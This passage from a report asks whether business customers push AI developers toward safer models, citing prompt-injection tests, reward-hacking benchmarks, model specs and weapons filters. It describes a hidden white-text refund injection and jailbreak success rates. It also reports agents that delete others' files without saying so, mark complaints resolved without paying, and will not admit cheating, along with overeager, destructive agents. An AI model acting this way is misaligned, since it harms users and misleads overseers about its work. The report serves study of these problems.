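The most common complaint, in 43% of reports, was that the agent had been overeager and done more than the user wanted. In 17%, it had destroyed something. Nobody has verified the reports, and "severe" here can mean losing a programmer's files, while in debates about AI the word usually describes catastrophes. Still, a developer could learn a lot from the reports, for free, about what its business customers dislike. The collection doesn't record whether any developer fixed any of these problems.

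### What developers publish for business customers

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a long document describing how they tested it and what they found. Many now report how well the model resists *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, an airline passenger could upload a medical certificate containing a line of white text that tells the airline's chatbot to approve a full refund.

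Deployers have reason to care about this because they would pay the refund, and they can do little about it themselves because their filters catch only crude attempts. If deployers' demands influence developers at all, they should do so in this case.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 suggests that developers do change their models in response to deployers. The company said that many customers use Claude for critical tasks and want to be sure it can withstand attacks by hackers, and it presented the model's resistance to prompt injection as an answer to that demand. In a test by Gray Swan, a security company, a single attack succeeded about 5% of the time, and an attacker allowed ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. Both rates were lower than those of the competing models in the comparison, but the second is still too high to reassure a deployer such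 as an airline.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for improving accuracy when it announced Claude 3. It said that businesses rely on its models to serve their own customers, so the models' answers had to be accurate at a large scale. This closely resembles the argument from blame. A company has an incentive to tell customers that it listens to them when it is selling a product, so these statements don't prove what motivated the engineers. But they show which kinds of safety Anthropic expected to help it sell the model.

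### Who decides what OpenAI's models do

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the reasons for OpenAI's choices at more length, including how the company writes the Spec and how much control the company leaves to others. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean the businesses that build on its models, which are deployers and vendors in this report's terms.

The Spec distinguishes between hard rules and defaults. No business or user can override a hard rule, so an airline can't make its chatbot help a passenger build a bomb. The hard rules mostly forbid the model from contributing to catastrophes or physical injury, breaking the law, or undermining the order of priority among its instructions. A default is what the model does unless told otherwise. The airline can change the chatbot's tone with a line in the system prompt, or have it argue from a particular point of view by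 explicitly telling it to.

These controls help a deployer adapt a model to its business, but they don't improve every aspect of the model's safety. The airline can instruct the chatbot to flag unreliable answers about refund rules, but an instruction can't make the chatbot better at detecting which answers are unreliable.

OpenAI says it updates the Spec in response to public issues and feedback, problems it finds itself, changes to its policies, and new capabilities and products. An airline's complaint could fall under the first, but OpenAI doesn't list business customers as a separate source. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which suggests that OpenAI also considers its own standing with governments and the public when it decides how its models should behave.

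In the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the change on what the models can do, explaining that they are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the company will keep improving the Spec as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback, which could include what deployers tell it.

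Several of the changes do suit customers. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that the model adapts to what people prefer, and added guidance on how to use context, such as memories of earlier conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. The one demotion he noticed was of the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. It moved from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it.

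An airline's AI agent that changes bookings might, as a side effect, cancel a passenger's return flight along with the outbound one. Moving the principle gives customers such as the airline more control but removes a fixed protection. Mowshowitz was sad about the change, although he reports that Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference.

The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, and the company acknowledges that the models its customers use don't fully follow it yet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide for companies that use AI, warns that they can find out how well a model follows the Spec only by using the model. OpenAI has published a set of tests based on the Spec, and the company's results show newer models complying better than older ones. A buyer choosing between OpenAI and Google needs tests that cover both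 companies' models.

### Whether buyers can compare models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures *reward hacking*, or cheating, where an AI agent finds a way to look successful without doing the job properly. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

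The results vary widely. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's two newest models each cheated in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gray Swan chose situations in which cheating is possible and tempting, so an airline shouldn't expect these rates in ordinary use. But it tested every model on the same situations, and a few unusual ones probably don't explain a gap this large.

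Deployers might also fail to notice cheating, or even welcome it. Suppose an airline tells its agent to resolve as many complaints as possible, and the agent marks complaints as resolved without paying the refunds. The airline's figures improve, and unless somebody checks the cases, the airline may decide that this is the better model.

Which model is safest depends on the test. Google did best in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, and Claude models came just behind. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, gives a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. An airline whose chatbot reads documents from strangers should care most about this test, while one whose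 agent works through long tasks alone should probably care more about cheating.

The tracker also covers severe harms. For three models released in November 2026, it reports both the rate of cheating and how often a single attempt got past the safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Cheated | Chemical safeguards failed | Biological safeguards failed |
|---|---|---|---|
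| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On these figures, a buyer who chose a model only because it cheats least would also get the strongest protection against weapons misuse. Three models from two developers are too few to show that less cheating and stronger protection usually go together.

An earlier comparison would have favoured Anthropic over OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, counted how often models broke the rules in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. The differences among the OpenAI models could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4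 and Claude is about 2.4 standard errors if the runs were independent, so it is probably real. In Gray Swan's test of newer models, OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. The tests differ too, so the change doesn't show that OpenAI improved faster, but an airline that signed a three-year contract based on one table could soon regret it.

Developers could reduce these rates if customers pressed them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. A deployer has few ways to find the problem without tests like these. When the institute asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

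### Whether safety scores affect sales

Gray Swan wants the tracker to help businesses choose models. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, told TechCrunch that a company running an open-weight model on its own computers would want to know that the model had reasonable alignment built in. He hopes for a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as capability. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It has also worked with Nvidia on 12 further tests, even though Nvidia's model did badly on prompt injection.

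The tracker is too new to have affected sales, and earlier evidence isn't encouraging. Respondents to Menlo's survey changed models mainly for performance, and the US government signed an agreement with xAI two months after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler.

A researcher could look for an effect without much work, because OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses and programmers access to hundreds of models, publishes how much text each one processes. If buyers care about cheating, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 should lose traffic in the weeks after 1 December compared with models of similar price and ability that scored well. A fall wouldn't show that airlines were leaving too, because OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy. But if OpenRouter's customers stayed, the scores would be unlikely to matter to companies with contracts and software built around one model.

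Buyers may also use the scores to press their current supplier for improvements. An airline could show Google the table in their next negotiation and ask when the figure will fall. Developers could then improve their models without any visible change in sales, as in Tsoy's model.

### Protection that deployers don't pay for

False refund advice and prompt injection both cost the deployer money, but safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect outsiders and may even disadvantage the deployer.

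Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that monitor a model's inputs and outputs, developed mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the filters reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 24%.

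If an airline's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and the filters wrongly block 0.38% of them, 38 passengers a day would have to speak to a person. At $5 each, the airline would pay about $69,000 a year for protection against attacks it has no particular reason to fear. The real figure would probably be lower, since passengers' questions seldom resemble questions about nerve agents, but the airline still wouldn't benefit from the filters.

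Anthropic began using such filters on its most capable model in May 2025 because its own safety policy called for them. In January 2026 its researchers described a version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing power. At that rate the airline would lose 5 conversations a day instead of 38. Customers' dislike of needless refusals can therefore help reduce severe harms when a developer has already decided to keep the safeguard and looks for a way to make it less annoying. A developer that hasn't decided to keep it has a reason to remove it instead, because customers dislike the refusals.

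### Customers who want fewer restrictions

OpenAI moved towards fewer restrictions in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the new Spec's statement that refusing to discuss a topic is "itself a form of agenda". Most of the Spec consisted of guidelines that users and businesses could override, which OpenAI presented as a way to let them fully customise the model within set limits.

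Fewer refusals can improve safety as well as convenience. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal usually wants to avoid giving it. But deployers judge a drop in refusals by how many customers it satisfies, and they will rarely learn about the very few people the model should have refused.

A developer can sometimes relax a restriction only for customers who need more access. Security companies complained that safeguards against hacking also blocked people who defend computer systems, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals prove who they are and then use its models for work that the safeguards would otherwise hinder. This works when customers are easy to identify and the developer checks them properly.

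In early 2026, the US Defense Department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, despite Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department called the company a risk to its supply chain, which also threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day its talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

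No other deployer has put as much public pressure on a developer as the Pentagon put on Anthropic. The Pentagon had a large budget, other suppliers and a precise demand over surveillance, and it carried out its threat to leave. Anthropic still refused. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1.2% of the revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, so the company could afford the direct loss. A developer in that position can also refuse a bank that asks for more testing.

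The dispute was about terms of use rather than training. But the deployer used its power to remove limits, which is a reason to doubt that more powerful deployers would always make AI safer.

### What happened to clothing factories

Companies that sell to the public have changed their suppliers' behaviour before. In the 1990s campaigners accused Nike, Adidas and Reebok of selling shoes made by badly paid workers in Indonesia. Like most deployers, these brands didn't make the product themselves. Shoppers had heard of the brands but not of the factories that supplied them.

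Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, compared wages before and after the campaigns at foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted regions and industries, and at factories elsewhere. The campaigns led to large increases in real wages. Targeted factories also invested less and earned lower profits, and the smaller ones were more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant fall in employment.

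An earlier version of the research, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), reported that unskilled workers' real wages rose 50% at the targeted factories. The minimum wage doubled in the same period, partly because of pressure from the US government, so part of that increase came from governments rather than the campaigns.

Like the victims of most severe AI harms, the workers were outsiders rather than customers. Armour and colleagues found that investors ignore harm to outsiders, but here campaigners persuaded shoppers to care about strangers. Reputation could work the same way for AI if somebody organised a campaign. That would be easier for something already happening, such as Grok's sexualised images, than for an attack that might never happen.

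Three conditions helped the clothing campaigns. The first was that people could trace a shoe to a factory. A journalist could visit and photograph the factory, and the brand knew which factories it had hired. An airline that buys directly from OpenAI also knows its supplier, but one that buys from a vendor may not know which model it is using in a given month, and its passengers usually know even less.

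The brands were also much bigger than the factories. A factory that made most of its shoes for Nike could hardly afford to lose the contract. In AI, the developer is usually bigger than the deployer. An airline that pays Anthropic $100,000 a year provides about 0.00015% of Anthropic's revenue, at the rate Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. Cloud companies and the largest vendors are exceptions, though even Amazon has to carry out the human review that Anthropic requires for the Claude Fable 5 models.

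The third condition was monitoring. An inspector can compare a payslip with the legal minimum, and a factory can't easily change every payslip before the next visit. Gray Swan's tracker monitors models in a similar way, but a developer may release a new version before anyone has finished studying the last one. Both factory inspectors and AI auditors can also miss problems.

Small buyers can make up for their size by acting together. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, groups of clothing brands agreed on common safety rules for their suppliers. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 of these brands, which enforced a legal requirement for safety committees at a randomly chosen subset of 84 factories. Those factories complied with the law better than the others and their committees became more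 effective, with no harm to wages, employment or productivity. The improvement came mainly from factories that were already well managed.

Airlines could do the same with refund advice. They could write a shared set of questions, use it to test every developer's models twice a year, and agree not to renew with any supplier whose models fell below a set score. A developer that can ignore one airline would find it harder to ignore 50. The airlines would need legal advice first, because competition law restricts joint boycotts. They would also have little reason to include questions about biological weapons.
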